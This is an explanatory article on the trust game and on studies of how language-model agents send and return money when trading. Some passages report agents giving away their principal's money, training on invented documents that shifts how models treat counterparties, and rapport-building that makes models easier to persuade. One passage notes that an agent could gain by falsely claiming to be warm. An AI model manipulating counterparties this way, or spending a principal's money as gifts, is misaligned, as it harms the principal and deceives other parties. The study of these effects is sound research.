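# Trust and reciprocity between AI agents that trade with each other

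## What trust and reciprocity mean when agents trade

An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a language model, that takes actions such as negotiating or paying without a person approving each step. It acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money and interests it represents, and deals with a counterparty, which may well be another agent. In the economist's sense, one agent trusts another when it hands over its principal's money or goods before anyone can be certain what the other will give back. The other agent reciprocates when it gives something in return.

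Suppose a retailer needs ten thousand product descriptions translated overnight and leaves the purchase to its agent. The agent finds a translation firm whose own agent offers to do the job for $10. The translations are worth $30 to the retailer, and producing them costs the firm $4 in computing. If both sides perform, the retailer gains $20 and the firm gains $6. But one side has to perform first. If the retailer's agent pays up front and no translations arrive, the retailer loses $10. If the firm's agent delivers up front and no payment arrives, the firm loses $4 and the retailer gets $30 worth of translations for nothing. The two have never traded before and don't have to trade again.

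### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, turned this problem into a laboratory experiment that economists now call the trust game. Two strangers start with $10 each. The first, the sender (often called the trustor), may pass any part of her $10 to the second, the receiver (or trustee), and the experimenter triples whatever she passes. The receiver then returns as much or as little of the tripled sum as he likes. The players stayed anonymous to each other and to the experimenters, and they played only once. These precautions were meant to rule out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as explanations of what people did.

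Write E for each player's endowment, x for the amount sent, m for the multiplier (3 in the original) and y for the amount returned. The payoffs are then:

- sender: E − x + y
- receiver: E + mx − y

Some versions give the receiver no endowment, and he ends with mx − y. To compare returns across stakes of different sizes, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, use the return ratio, the share of the multiplied amount that goes back:

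r = y / (mx)

Substituting y = rmx into the sender's payoff gives E + x(mr − 1). She gains when mr is greater than 1 and breaks even at r = 1/m. With a multiplier of 3, she needs a third of the tripled money back to recover her stake.

If both players care only about their own money, the receiver keeps everything, because nothing he does now can affect him later. The sender foresees this and sends nothing. Each ends with $10, although together they could have had $40.

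People do better than that, though not by much. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the original experiment, 30 of the 32 senders passed something, and the average was $5.16. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) reports that they got back an average of $4.66, so senders lost an average of 50 cents by trusting. A second group read a summary of the first group's decisions before playing. They sent only slightly more, $5.36 on average, but got $6.46 back. This is weak evidence that knowing the history raised returns, because the difference in returns was significant only at the 10% level.

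Pooling many experiments gives a steadier baseline. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, and Yan and colleagues take from that collection a mean return ratio of 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. At that ratio, if a sender gives $10, the receiver gets $30 and returns $11.16, so the sender makes $1.16. The break-even ratio of 0.333 is only about a third of a standard deviation below the mean, so a little bad luck or a slightly less generous population turns the profit into a loss, and in many experiments senders make no profit on average. In *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006), for example, students in Russia, South Africa and the United States returned 27%, which is $8.10 of the $30.

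Johnson and Mislin found that the share returned, 0.372 in their pooled data, depends on the multiplier and on whether the players are students. They also found that the amount sent depends on whether the counterpart is simulated, which is a reason not to expect human numbers to carry over unchanged when the other side is a machine. Studies also calculate the share returned differently. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports an average return of 34% among 7,236 people in six rich countries, but divides by everything the receiver holds, including his own endowment of 10. On that measure, somebody who sends 5 breaks even at 20% rather than about 33%, so the 34% return is more generous than it looks beside the pooled figure.

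### Trust or generosity

A sender who passes $5 to a stranger in the trust game may expect to get it back with interest. She may also want the stranger to have the $15 it becomes when tripled, since each dollar the stranger gains costs her only 33 cents. The trust game by itself doesn't show which motive led her to send the money.

Cox separated trust from generosity by running a second game identical to the first except that the receiver had no decision to make, and so could return nothing. Whatever a sender passes in this version is a gift. Anything more that senders pass in the ordinary game is trust, because they would have kept that money had they known none of it would come back. Senders passed $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 in the no-return game, so about two fifths of the average transfer ($2.34) was trust and the rest was giving. Thirteen of 32 senders passed all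 $10 when a return was possible, compared with four of 30 when it was not. Because different people played the two games, the comparison shows how much of the average transfer was trust, but not how much of any one person's transfer was.

Cox applied the same logic to receivers. In a third game, they began with the same unequal holdings that the ordinary game had produced, but no sender had chosen to give them anything. They still handed over $2.06 on average, against $4.94 in the ordinary game, and Cox read the gap as reciprocity, the repaying of a kindness. The evidence for reciprocity is weaker than the evidence for trust. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2016), in *Trust and reciprocity*, extended the design and found reciprocity once they took the players' initial inequality into account. But Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, reran Cox's three games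 online with American participants and found the trust gap again, but no significant reciprocity gap. Much of what receivers return may be plain kindness, which they would show to anybody who had ended up with less.

Researchers also disagree about whether people send money mainly because they expect a return or out of kindness. A liking for risk does not explain sending. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) describes many people who trust in the game yet turn down an equivalent lottery. Ashraf and colleagues concluded that expectations of return account for most of the variance in sending and kindness for a smaller part. Kovacs and colleagues found the reverse. What a person gives to a stranger in a simple division of money explained 12.5% of the variation in sending, while what the person expects back explained 6.6%. Their result deserves more weight because their sample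 is much larger and represents whole populations, whereas the earlier sample consisted of students. Even so, everything they measured left 82% of the variation unexplained.

The no-return control matters at least as much for software as it does for people. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) tests language models on both the trust game and the no-return version. Without the second, we couldn't tell whether a model's large transfer reflected a forecast about the counterparty or a habit of giving.

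### Measures of fairness

A return can leave the sender better off and still look mean. The most natural standard is an equal split of the surplus. Sending x creates a surplus of (m − 1)x, and if each side is to have half of it, the receiver must return the stake plus half the surplus:

y = x + (m − 1)x/2, or r = (m + 1)/(2m)

When the sender passes $10 and the multiplier is 3, the surplus is $20 and the equal split returns $20 of the $30, a ratio of two thirds. Of the 13 receivers in Cox's experiment whose senders had passed everything, three returned $20 and four returned nothing. Kovacs and colleagues found that when senders pass half their stake, returns cluster around two amounts, the one that lets the sender break even and the one that leaves both players with the same amount.

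Splitting the surplus equally leaves the players with equal holdings only if they started with equal holdings. In the version Ashraf and colleagues ran, the sender started with 100 units and the receiver with none. If the sender passes all 100, which becomes 300, the receiver must return 200 to split the surplus equally but only 150 to equalize final holdings. Firms rarely start with equal holdings, so anyone who calls a deal between their agents fair should say which kind of equality they mean.

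Economists often put a number on unequal holdings with the Gini coefficient, the same one that statisticians apply to national incomes. For n parties with payoffs a₁ to aₙ and mean payoff ā it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (2n²ā)

and for two parties with payoffs a and b this shrinks to |a − b| / (2(a + b)). Zero means equality. With two parties the maximum is 0.5, which is what results when one of them has everything. The table works through a game in which each player starts with $10 and the multiplier is 3. In every row but the first, the sender passes the full $10.

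| Outcome | Return ratio | Returned | Sender ends with | Receiver ends with | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender passes nothing | none | none | $10 | $10 | 0 |
| Receiver keeps everything | 0 | $0 | $0 | $40 | 0.50 |
| Sender breaks even | 0.333 | $10 | $10 | $30 | 0.25 |
| Human mean | 0.372 | $11.16 | $11.16 | $28.84 | 0.22 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 0.667 | $20 | $20 | $20 | 0 |

A Gini coefficient is useful only alongside the total, because it measures how evenly money is split, not how much there is. In the first and last rows, two players who refuse to deal get the same perfect score as two who double their money and share it.

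Inequity aversion builds the dislike of unequal outcomes into a player's own preferences. In the model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, player i facing player j has the utility

Uᵢ = aᵢ − α · max(aⱼ − aᵢ, 0) − β · max(aᵢ − aⱼ, 0)

where α measures how much i minds being behind and β how much i minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α: people mind being behind at least as much. Take a receiver who holds $40 while the sender holds nothing, with β = 0.6. Keeping it all gives him 40 − 0.6 × 40 = 16. Returning $20 gives him 20, so he returns it. With β = 0.4 the comparison is 24 against 20 and he keeps the money. The dividing line is one half, because each dollar he returns costs him a dollar and narrows the gap by two.

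Inequity aversion makes betrayal worse for the sender. If receivers either split equally or keep everything, a selfish sender who passes $10 ends with $20 or nothing, and will pass it if the chance of a split is at least one half. A sender with α = 0.5 values ending with nothing at −20, because she is also $40 behind the receiver, so she needs a chance of at least three quarters. But the model doesn't explain everything senders do. When both players start with $10 and the receiver can't return anything, passing a dollar leaves the sender $4 behind, so inequity aversion alone would lead her to pass nothing. In Cox's no-return game, 19 of 30 senders passed something. They must have cared about the other player's gain, or about making the total larger, for its own sake.

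### Over-trust and under-reciprocation

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, stress that willingness to trust others is not always tied to their trustworthiness. An agent over-trusts when it puts more money at risk with a counterparty than the evidence about the counterparty's likely conduct justifies.

The trust game makes this definition exact. If r̂ is the return ratio that the evidence supports, the expected gain from sending x is x(mr̂ − 1). For a principal who cares only about expected money, sending anything is over-trust when r̂ is below 1/m, and there is no reason to hold any of the stake back when r̂ is above 1/m. Most principals will also want to limit how much they could lose, even when the odds are good, and an agent that exceeds that limit has over-trusted too.

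Whether an agent over-trusted depends on the evidence it had when it sent the money, not on how a single deal turned out. If an agent sends $10 on sound evidence of a ratio of one half and gets nothing back, it was unlucky but did not over-trust. An agent that sends $10 to a counterparty with a record of 0.27 has over-trusted, even if it happens to get $20 back.

Human senders sometimes over-trust. In the experiment by Ashraf and colleagues, senders predicted returns rather well, except for the largest transfers. Those who sent all 100 units expected about 150 back, but receivers returned about 100. Senders expected a return ratio of one half and got one third, so they only broke even on a transfer they had expected to profit from. However, 38% of those who sent something expected to get back less than they had sent. They were making a gift, and their beliefs may have been accurate, so it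 would be wrong to call this over-trust.

Under-reciprocation means returning so little that the sender loses by trusting, which happens when the return ratio is below 1/m, where m is the multiplier. This threshold is much lower than a fair return. If a sender's $10 is tripled to $30 and the receiver returns $10, the receiver keeps the entire surplus, but the sender breaks even. Returning 40% leaves the sender with a profit when the multiplier is 3 and a loss when it is 2, so a return ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the multiplier.

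### Generosity with a principal's money

A player in the laboratory owns the $10 and can be as generous as she likes, but an agent is spending someone else's money. If the agent receives $30 and returns $20 when $10 would have repaid the sender in full, it has given a stranger $10 of its principal's money. An experimenter would score the agent as highly trustworthy, but its principal might reasonably see a breach of duty, as a shop owner would if a manager undercharged friendly customers.

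An agent can also be over-generous when it sends money. If it copied the average sender in Cox's experiment, it would send $5.97, including the $3.63 that people give even when they can't get anything back. A person who makes such a gift at least has the satisfaction of giving, but a principal whose agent makes it doesn't.

An agent can be loyal to its principal without keeping all the money it can. If the principal has agreed to a price, or to refund faulty work, then paying is an obligation and keeping the money breaks the agreement. A return may also be an investment, when the counterparty will bring more business or tell others how it was treated. Any other return is a gift, and whether the agent may make gifts is up to the principal. The one-shot trust game has no contract and no future business or reputation to protect, so in money terms every dollar that a receiver returns is a gift.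 A high return ratio in that game is decent evidence about how an agent will treat counterparties, but it is no evidence that the agent looks after its principal, and may be evidence against it. The inequity-aversion model has the same problem. The payoffs in its formula belong to the two principals, and the weights α and β ought to be the principal's own, not a preference for fairness that the agent acquired in training.

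Recourse also changes when the trader is an agent, though an injured party can in principle still go after the human or firm behind it. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that agents should settle their dealings on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, because ordinary enforcement does not work on them. An agent has no legal status, nobody can sue, fine or shame it, and the worst that can happen to it is termination. This is true of the software, but it leaves out the principal. By Xu's own account, today's agents still depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

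The human behind an agent can be hard to find. Xu counts it as an advantage of blockchains that anyone can create an identity and start trading by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. But this also means that the operator of an agent that has just cheated someone can discard its identity and create a new one. An operator can also run a hundred identities at once that look like independent traders, which computer scientists call Sybil identities. Each loss may also be too small to take to court, even if the total is not. Xu imagines an agent paying a tenth of a cent for a single query to a model, and a million losses of that size come to $1,000.

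A cardholder can often dispute a charge and get the money back. On most public blockchains, a confirmed transfer stands unless the recipient chooses to return it, so the payer is in the same position as the sender in the trust game. Berg and colleagues took care to remove reputation, contracts and punishment from their experiment. Two agents that use disposable names and irreversible payments can end up trading under much the same conditions without anyone intending it.

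### Which side is the sender

The sender in a trade is whichever side is exposed first, and that may be the buyer or the seller.

Delivering first is the arrangement that most closely matches the trust game. *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness* presents the game to its players as a trade of this kind. One player entrusts goods worth 50 points on the local market to another, who sells them elsewhere for 150 and then decides whether to return 100, 75, 50 or nothing. The multiplier is 3, a return of 50 lets the first player break even, and a return of 100 gives each side a gain of 50. In the translation deal, the translation firm risks the $4 it spends on computing, and the work is worth $30 to the retailer, so the multiplier is 7.5. The agreed price of $10 is a return ratio of one third. In the standard game that ratio would only break even, but here the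 translation firm breaks even at 13%, so the price leaves it $6 ahead. An equal split of the surplus would have set the price at $17.

When the buyer pays first, the buyer is the sender, but the trust game fits less closely because the retailer's $10 does not grow on its way to the translation firm. The extra value appears only if the firm does the work, so a firm that defaults keeps $10, not $30. The break-even rule still applies, but to a probability instead of a ratio. If the chance of delivery is p, the retailer's expected gain is 30p − 10, and paying up front is worthwhile when p is above one third. Escrow reduces the retailer's exposure by having a third party or a program hold the $10 until the work meets agreed conditions.

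When agents share a pool, none of them moves first. Suppose the agents of several firms draw on one stock that replenishes itself in proportion to what they leave in it. Each unit an agent leaves counts as a unit sent, because it grows and anyone in the group may then take it. Each agent therefore sends to all the others and receives from all of them at the same time. An agent over-trusts if it holds back when the evidence indicates that the others will not, and under-reciprocates if it draws so heavily that those who held back would have done better to draw heavily too. The loss spreads over the whole group, so it is harder to tell who caused it than in a trade between two agents.

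## How much language models send and return

### Early models as senders

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) tested models that are now several generations old, but later researchers still use its version of the trust game. For the study, GPT-4 wrote 53 short biographies, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Each model then played the sender as each of these people, with $10 to send, and whatever it sent was tripled. In most of these roles, GPT-4 and the small open model Vicuna-7b each sent more than $5.97, the human average from Cox's experiment. One version of GPT-3.5 mostly sent less.

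GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average when the receiver could return money and $6.30 when the receiver could not. By Cox's subtraction, only 60 cents of GPT-4's transfer, or 9%, depended on the chance of a return, compared with $2.34, or 39%, for people. GPT-4's total was fairly close to the human total, but nearly all of it was a gift. This supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity much as people do. Smaller models such as Llama2-13b didn't send more when a return was possible.

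GPT-4's choices also depended on whether another player or a gamble decided the outcome. In another game, the sender could take a fixed sum or accept a 46% chance of doing better. Among GPT-4's characters, 72% accepted the chance when it depended on another player's choice, compared with 21% when it depended on a gamble. People lean the same way, but less strongly (54% and 29%).

These averages depend on the personas the models were given as well as on the models themselves. GPT-4 sent all $10 when playing someone with a strong belief in the goodness of humanity and $5 when playing an analyst. An agent that buys translations for a retailer will have instructions about the job but no life story, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to what it would send.

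### Measuring what a model expects back

A sender who wants a profit has to forecast the return ratio r. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yan and colleagues measured this forecast in 20 models, including members of the GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Llama and Qwen families. They wanted to find each model's prior, which is its probability distribution over r before it knows anything about the particular receiver.

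To estimate each model's prior, the experimenters built chains of predictions. The model first sees five past exchanges, in which senders gave $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 and receivers got $75 in all. It then predicts, in the role of a behavioural economist, what fraction the next receiver will return. The experimenters take that prediction as the true ratio, use it to generate five new random exchanges, and show them to the model afresh. They repeated this 30 times per chain and ran 270 chains for each model, with starting ratios between 0.1 and 0.9.

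Each prediction combines the evidence shown with the model's prior, and only $75 worth of evidence passes to the next step. The starting point therefore matters less with each step, while the prior shifts every prediction in the same direction. If the model reasons perfectly and its prior has the human mean of 0.372, each step leaves about 82% of the distance to that mean. A chain that starts at 0.9 moves on average to 0.80, then to 0.72, and is within 0.01 of 0.372 after 20 steps. The real chains also typically settled within 20 steps.

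The chain is guaranteed to recover the full prior only if each prediction is a random draw from the model's updated belief, but Yan and colleagues treat the prediction as the average of that belief. A model that always answered with the exact average would produce a curve with the right centre but too little spread. In the human example, the curve's standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of the true 0.114. The method is therefore better at finding the centre of a prior than its width.

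Yan and colleagues compared each model's curve p(r) with the human curve h(r) by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = ∫ p(r) ln[p(r)/h(r)] dr

which is zero when the two curves are identical and grows as they separate. GPT-4.1 came closest to people, with a divergence of 0.130. For a sense of scale, sliding the human curve sideways by about 0.06 would produce roughly the same number. A slide of that size downward would put the mean at 0.31, below the break-even ratio of one third, so even a small divergence can matter to a sender.

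GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast had means below the human mean. This goes against most earlier comparisons. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates 15 studies, largely from their abstracts, and finds models mostly fairer or more cooperative than people. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had priors with two peaks, as if receivers came in two kinds. The mean of such a prior can be misleading because it may fall between the peaks, at a ratio to which the model assigns low probability.

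Models that gave riskier answers on a safety benchmark tended to have more human-like priors. The correlation is only suggestive, because Yan and colleagues tried three benchmarks and the p-value of 0.039 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

### What one bad return does to a forecast

The theory behind the chains also describes how a sender should revise its forecast after dealing with a receiver. The prior is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The return y is binomial, as if the receiver decided separately about each of the mx dollars and returned it with probability r:

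- prior: r ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β)
- return: y ~ Binomial(mx, r)
- updated belief: r ~ Beta(α + y, β + mx − y)

The update is simple bookkeeping. The sender adds every dollar that came back to α and every dollar that did not to β.

The human figures, a mean of μ = 0.372 and a standard deviation of σ = 0.114, give a Beta prior. A Beta distribution has α + β = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, which is about 17 here, so the prior is Beta(6.3, 10.7). A sender with this prior starts out as if it had already seen receivers get $17 and return $6.30.

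Now the sender passes $10 and gets back $3 of the $30. The sender's belief becomes Beta(9.3, 37.7), and the expected ratio falls to 9.3/47, or about 0.20. Sending another $10 to the same receiver would lose about $4 on average, so a sender who cares only about expected money stops after one bad exchange.

The forecast falls this fast because the model counts each dollar as an independent observation. One exchange supplies 30 observations, nearly twice the weight of the whole prior. But a receiver usually makes one decision about the $30, not 30 decisions about a dollar each. The choice of unit is also arbitrary, and it changes the answer a great deal:

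| What counts as one observation | Observations in the exchange | Expected ratio afterwards | Expected result of sending $10 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cent | 3,000 | 0.10 | loss of $6.95 |
| A dollar | 30 | 0.20 | loss of $4.05 |
| The whole exchange | 1 | 0.36 | profit of $0.71 |

If the whole exchange counts as one observation, the sender should try again, and its forecast falls below break-even only after three such returns. Neither extreme is right for every receiver. A receiver that keeps 90% of the money has probably revealed a policy, so the return should count for more than one observation, but it may also have been an accident.

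The binomial assumption also fits human receivers badly. With Beta(6.3, 10.7) as the starting point, the chance that a receiver of $30 returns nothing is about one in 1,800, but four of the 13 receivers who got $30 in Cox's experiment returned nothing. Part of the reason is that the human curve comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the averages of whole experiments, and these vary much less than individuals do. An agent that used this curve as its initial belief about a single stranger would be far too sure that the stranger is typical. Yan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that r may change with the amount sent or from one interaction to the next.

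### Forecasts and a model's own returns

Yan and colleagues asked each model how much another player would return, and they present the answer, which they call the elicited prior, as a measure of how far the model itself repays trust. But a model might return much more or much less than it predicts others will. Somebody choosing a model to act as a sender can use the prediction directly, but somebody about to send money to that model needs to know how much it will return.

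To test whether GPT-4.1's elicited prior predicts its behavior, researchers showed the model one past exchange and had it play the receiver for transfers of different sizes. They then tried to predict its returns from that exchange and each of three priors. With a flat prior, which treats every return ratio as equally likely, the typical error (the root-mean-square deviation) was 0.161. The human prior reduced it to 0.127, and GPT-4.1's own elicited prior reduced it to 0.119. The human prior, which requires no experiment on the model, therefore achieved about four fifths of the elicited prior's improvement. Even the flat prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual returns, compared with 0.82 for the elicited prior, so most of the predictive success comes from the past exchange.

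An error of 0.119 on $30 is $3.57, about three times the $1.16 profit at the human mean, so we can't tell from the prediction whether sending $10 to GPT-4.1 would be profitable. GPT-4.1 is also an awkward choice for this test because its prior is the closest to the human one, and the two priors should predict nearly the same returns. GPT-5.2 or Grok-4.1-Fast would give a clearer answer.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) had language models play both sender and receiver, using profiles drawn from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. When Gemini 2.0 Flash played the receiver, it returned money roughly in proportion to the amount sent. Senders made a profit on most amounts, which means that the return ratio was usually above one third. Another model playing the same profiles sent and returned different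 amounts. Within each model, characters with a higher social class or more education sent more.

A few words of instruction can have a similar effect to a biography. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a language model short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and compared its choices with 119,147 decisions by people in ten game roles, including those of the trust game. They could closely match the range of human behaviour by varying three traits: risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. A firm that deploys a model can therefore change its default average transfer, either deliberately or by describing the agent's character carelessly.

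### What a model has read about people

Training can change the default too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether training a model on documents about people using AI for good or bad ends changes how it treats people. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on thousands of invented news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads. Every set of documents covered the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI assistants, and the sets differed only in the users' motives. In the prosocial set, for example, researchers use AI literature reviews to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners, while in the antisocial set they use them to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

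Each copy then played the sender in a trust game, with $10 to send and any amount sent tripled. The experimenters separately asked it to predict how much it would get back if it sent the full $10, so an answer above $10 predicted a profit. The other player was a person, a regular user of AI assistants, or an AI agent.

The prosocial copies expected more back than the antisocial ones from all three, and the gap was widest for AI-assistant users. They also sent more to people and to AI-assistant users, with a smaller difference for AI agents. The comparison with the original model is stranger. With no record of the counterparty's past conduct, the results were:

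| Counterparty | Original model expects back | Original model sends | Antisocial copies expect back | Antisocial copies send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $11.30 | $1.54 | $9.73 | $3.47 |
| AI-assistant user | $10.60 | $0.42 | $7.04 | $3.01 |
| AI agent | $14.48 | $1.04 | $8.83 | $5.29 |

The original model forecast a profit of $4.48 from sending everything to an AI agent, but sent only about a dollar. The antisocial copies forecast a loss of $1.17 and sent more than five dollars. Their forecasts varied enough between training runs that the true figure for AI agents could be break-even. Even so, forecasts that differ this much from the transfers can't mainly determine how much the models send. Risk aversion could explain why the original model sends so little, but not why a copy with a lower forecast sends five times as much. The antisocial copies also scored lower on a trust questionnaire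 than the other trained copies, yet sent strangers more than the original model did.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the training on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open model. As with Qwen3-32B, the prosocial copies sent an unfamiliar person more than the antisocial ones did, $3.40 against $1.10. But this time the prosocial copies expected slightly less back, $12.60 against $13.20.

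Kumar and colleagues tested whether evidence about the other player would override what a model had picked up in training. They showed each copy of Qwen a record of the other player's exchanges with earlier partners. In a reciprocal record the player had returned substantial amounts, and in an exploitative one very little. They also replaced the player's decision with a random device that had the same record. The table gives the average amount sent after ten exchanges.

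| Who decides the return | Record | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | reciprocal | $8.60 | $7.30 | $6.20 |
| AI-assistant user | reciprocal | $8.60 | $3.70 | $6.00 |
| Person | exploitative | $4.30 | $0.10 | $3.90 |
| Random device | reciprocal | $8.90 | $9.00 | $5.10 |
| Random device | exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 | $3.60 |

When the counterparty was a person, a good record brought the amounts sent by the prosocial and antisocial copies within $1.30 of each other. The antisocial copies still sent nearly $5 less than the prosocial copies to an AI-assistant user with an equally good record, even though both groups expected a return of about $15. Marking a person's record as verified by the platform did not remove the differences either.

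When the other person had a bad record, the antisocial copies made the better decision. Someone who has returned very little in ten exchanges will probably return little again, so the $4.30 that the prosocial copies sent is over-trust. More evidence made their decision worse, since they sent nothing after only three exploitative exchanges. The original model behaved just as oddly, sending $3.90 to a person with a long record of exploiting partners but $1.54 to a complete stranger. One possible explanation, which Kumar and colleagues did not test, is that a long record also shows many earlier senders handing over money, and the model imitates them. Until somebody tests this, it would be unwise to assume that an agent will protect its principal better just because it has seen a longer history.

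In the device results, the antisocial copies sent eight cents to a person and $7.19 to a machine after the same exploitative record, which shows that they were not applying a general caution about bad odds. GPT-4 in 2024 had the opposite preference, choosing a chance that depended on a person over an equal chance that depended on a gamble. Both preferences are mistakes for a principal, who loses the same dollar whether it goes to a person, a machine or a gamble.

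A small share of stories about exploitative users in the training text was enough to instill these beliefs, which matters because nobody would train a commercial model on such stories alone. When these antisocial documents made up 1% of the text, the copies endorsed antisocial claims about AI users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Transfers depended less on the share of antisocial documents, with copies sending an unfamiliar person $4.38 at 1% and $3.51 at 100%. The experiment covers two open models of moderate size, and its transfers were hypothetical, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

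### AI and human counterparties

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, most models sent more to a receiver labeled as human than to one labeled as a language-model agent. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent 40 cents more to humans and 84 cents less to agents than it sent to an unlabeled receiver. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the original Qwen3-32B also sent more to a person ($1.54) than to an AI agent ($1.04), although it predicted that the agent would return $3.18 more than the person.

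Training could change whether Qwen sent more money to AI agents or to people. The copies trained on texts about exploitative human users sent AI agents $5.29 and people $3.47. Kumar and colleagues also trained copies on texts about misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend), and these sent less to AI agents ($1.97) than to people ($2.90), but again expected more back from the agents. A model's forecasts of what it will get back therefore don't show which kind of counterparty it will send more money to.

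An older experiment found more generosity toward machines. In December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich offered OpenAI models real tokens, the units in which the company sells the models' services (*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, 2023). They first tested whether each model would take as many tokens as possible when nobody else was affected. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, did so in 92% of trials, while three smaller models did so in less than a fifth. Each model then decided how much of an endowment to share with a recipient who could return nothing. text-davinci-003 gave other AI models a median of 32% to 36%, depending on the recipient, compared with 22% for the human experimenter and 24% for a charity.

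Johnson and Obradovich cautiously likened this to favouring one's own group or kin. But the conditions also differed in how the tokens would be used. Johnson and Obradovich promised to spend the other AI model's share on running it, whereas the experimenter would keep the cash value of his. A model inclined to use tokens for AI services would produce the same result without any preference for its own kind. The result is also consistent with the trust games, since a model could readily give to an AI system while avoiding relying on it to pay. For the principal, a habit of giving may cost more than a habit of trusting, because the tokens are gone even if the other system is honest.

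The sender's description also affects what a model expects a receiver to return. Yan and colleagues repeated their chains with GPT-4.1 and gave the sender various identities, including "an AI", a doctor and several public figures. The mean return ratio ranged from 0.298 to 0.447, so the description alone could decide whether a sender should expect a profit or a loss. They then tried to explain the differences by warmth, meaning good intentions towards others, and competence, using four invented senders who were high or low in each:

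| Sender | Expected return ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 0.18 |
| Competent only | 0.20 |
| Warm only | 0.35 |
| Warm and competent | 0.45 |

This pattern accounted for 81% of the variation in expected returns when applied to the original identities, using GPT-4.1's own ratings of their warmth and competence. Competence alone barely raised the expected return. GPT-4.1 predicted that a sender known for competence but not warmth would lose 40% of what it sent, while one known for both would gain about a third. If GPT-4.1 treated its own counterparties according to the same stereotype, a trading agent could raise its returns without expense by describing itself as warm, a claim the other side can't check.

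## Whether stated trust predicts what an agent does

A firm could try to predict how much money its agent will risk with a counterparty by asking the agent how much it trusts that counterparty. Whether higher stated trust means more money risked is worth checking, because models' forecasts of what they would get back in the trust game poorly predicted what they sent.

Buyl and colleagues checked this in July 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They paired each model with a copy of itself, tried to build trust between the copies, and then measured how much one copy (the subject) trusted the other (the partner).

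### Building trust and measuring it

Some subjects had a friendly chat with the partner, three messages each, in which the partner might use humor, empathy or compliments. Others saw a scripted history, a prewritten conversation that appeared to be from their own past, such as one between two collaborators planning a podcast. Others received a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, which might describe the partner as a trusted confidant. The experimenters also combined the system prompts with small talk, bringing the total to 24 variants.

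The study measured trust with a questionnaire, requests for money and attempts at persuasion. The questionnaire, which comes from research on close relationships, has 18 questions about the partner's dependability and predictability and the subject's faith in the partner. The requests for money used 12 investment prompts, each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In the persuasion attempts, the partner tried to talk the subject out of its answer to a contested question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere or which of two politicians had done more good.

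The investment prompts measure more than trust. Several are loans at 10% interest or versions of the trust game, but two are requests for money with no prospect of a return. Another two describe a joint project that multiplies the players' contributions by 2 or 5 and splits the proceeds equally. When the multiplier is 5, each dollar a player contributes returns $2.50 to that player whatever the partner does, so a purely selfish player would invest everything without trusting anybody.

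### What small talk changed

Before any trust-building, the three models invested 58%, 75% and 79% of the maximum when the budget was $10. With $1,000 the figures were 42%, 65% and 79%, and with $100,000 they were 33%, 71% and 75%. The average fell from 71% to 60% as the stakes rose, but the first model accounts for three quarters of that fall. The other two would have risked most of $100,000 on a counterparty they knew nothing about.

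At the higher stakes, building rapport made DeepSeek invest significantly less, which Buyl and colleagues read as a sign of distrust. This may have been sound caution, since a friendly stranger who suddenly asks for $100,000 resembles a fraudster, but the experiment can't show why DeepSeek invested less. Across all three models, with $100,000 to invest, the "trusted confidant" prompt raised average investment by 12 points on its own but lowered it by 13 points when small talk came first, even though that combination raised the subjects' stated faith in the partner by 12 points.

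Every kind of trust-building made the subjects easier to persuade. The partner wrote one argument for each question before any trust-building began, and the experimenters reused it word for word in every variant. If the partner had written a new argument after each chat, the experimenters couldn't have told whether the subject had become more receptive or the partner more convincing. With the argument fixed, the eight kinds of small talk made subjects switch their yes-or-no answers 16 to 18 points more often.

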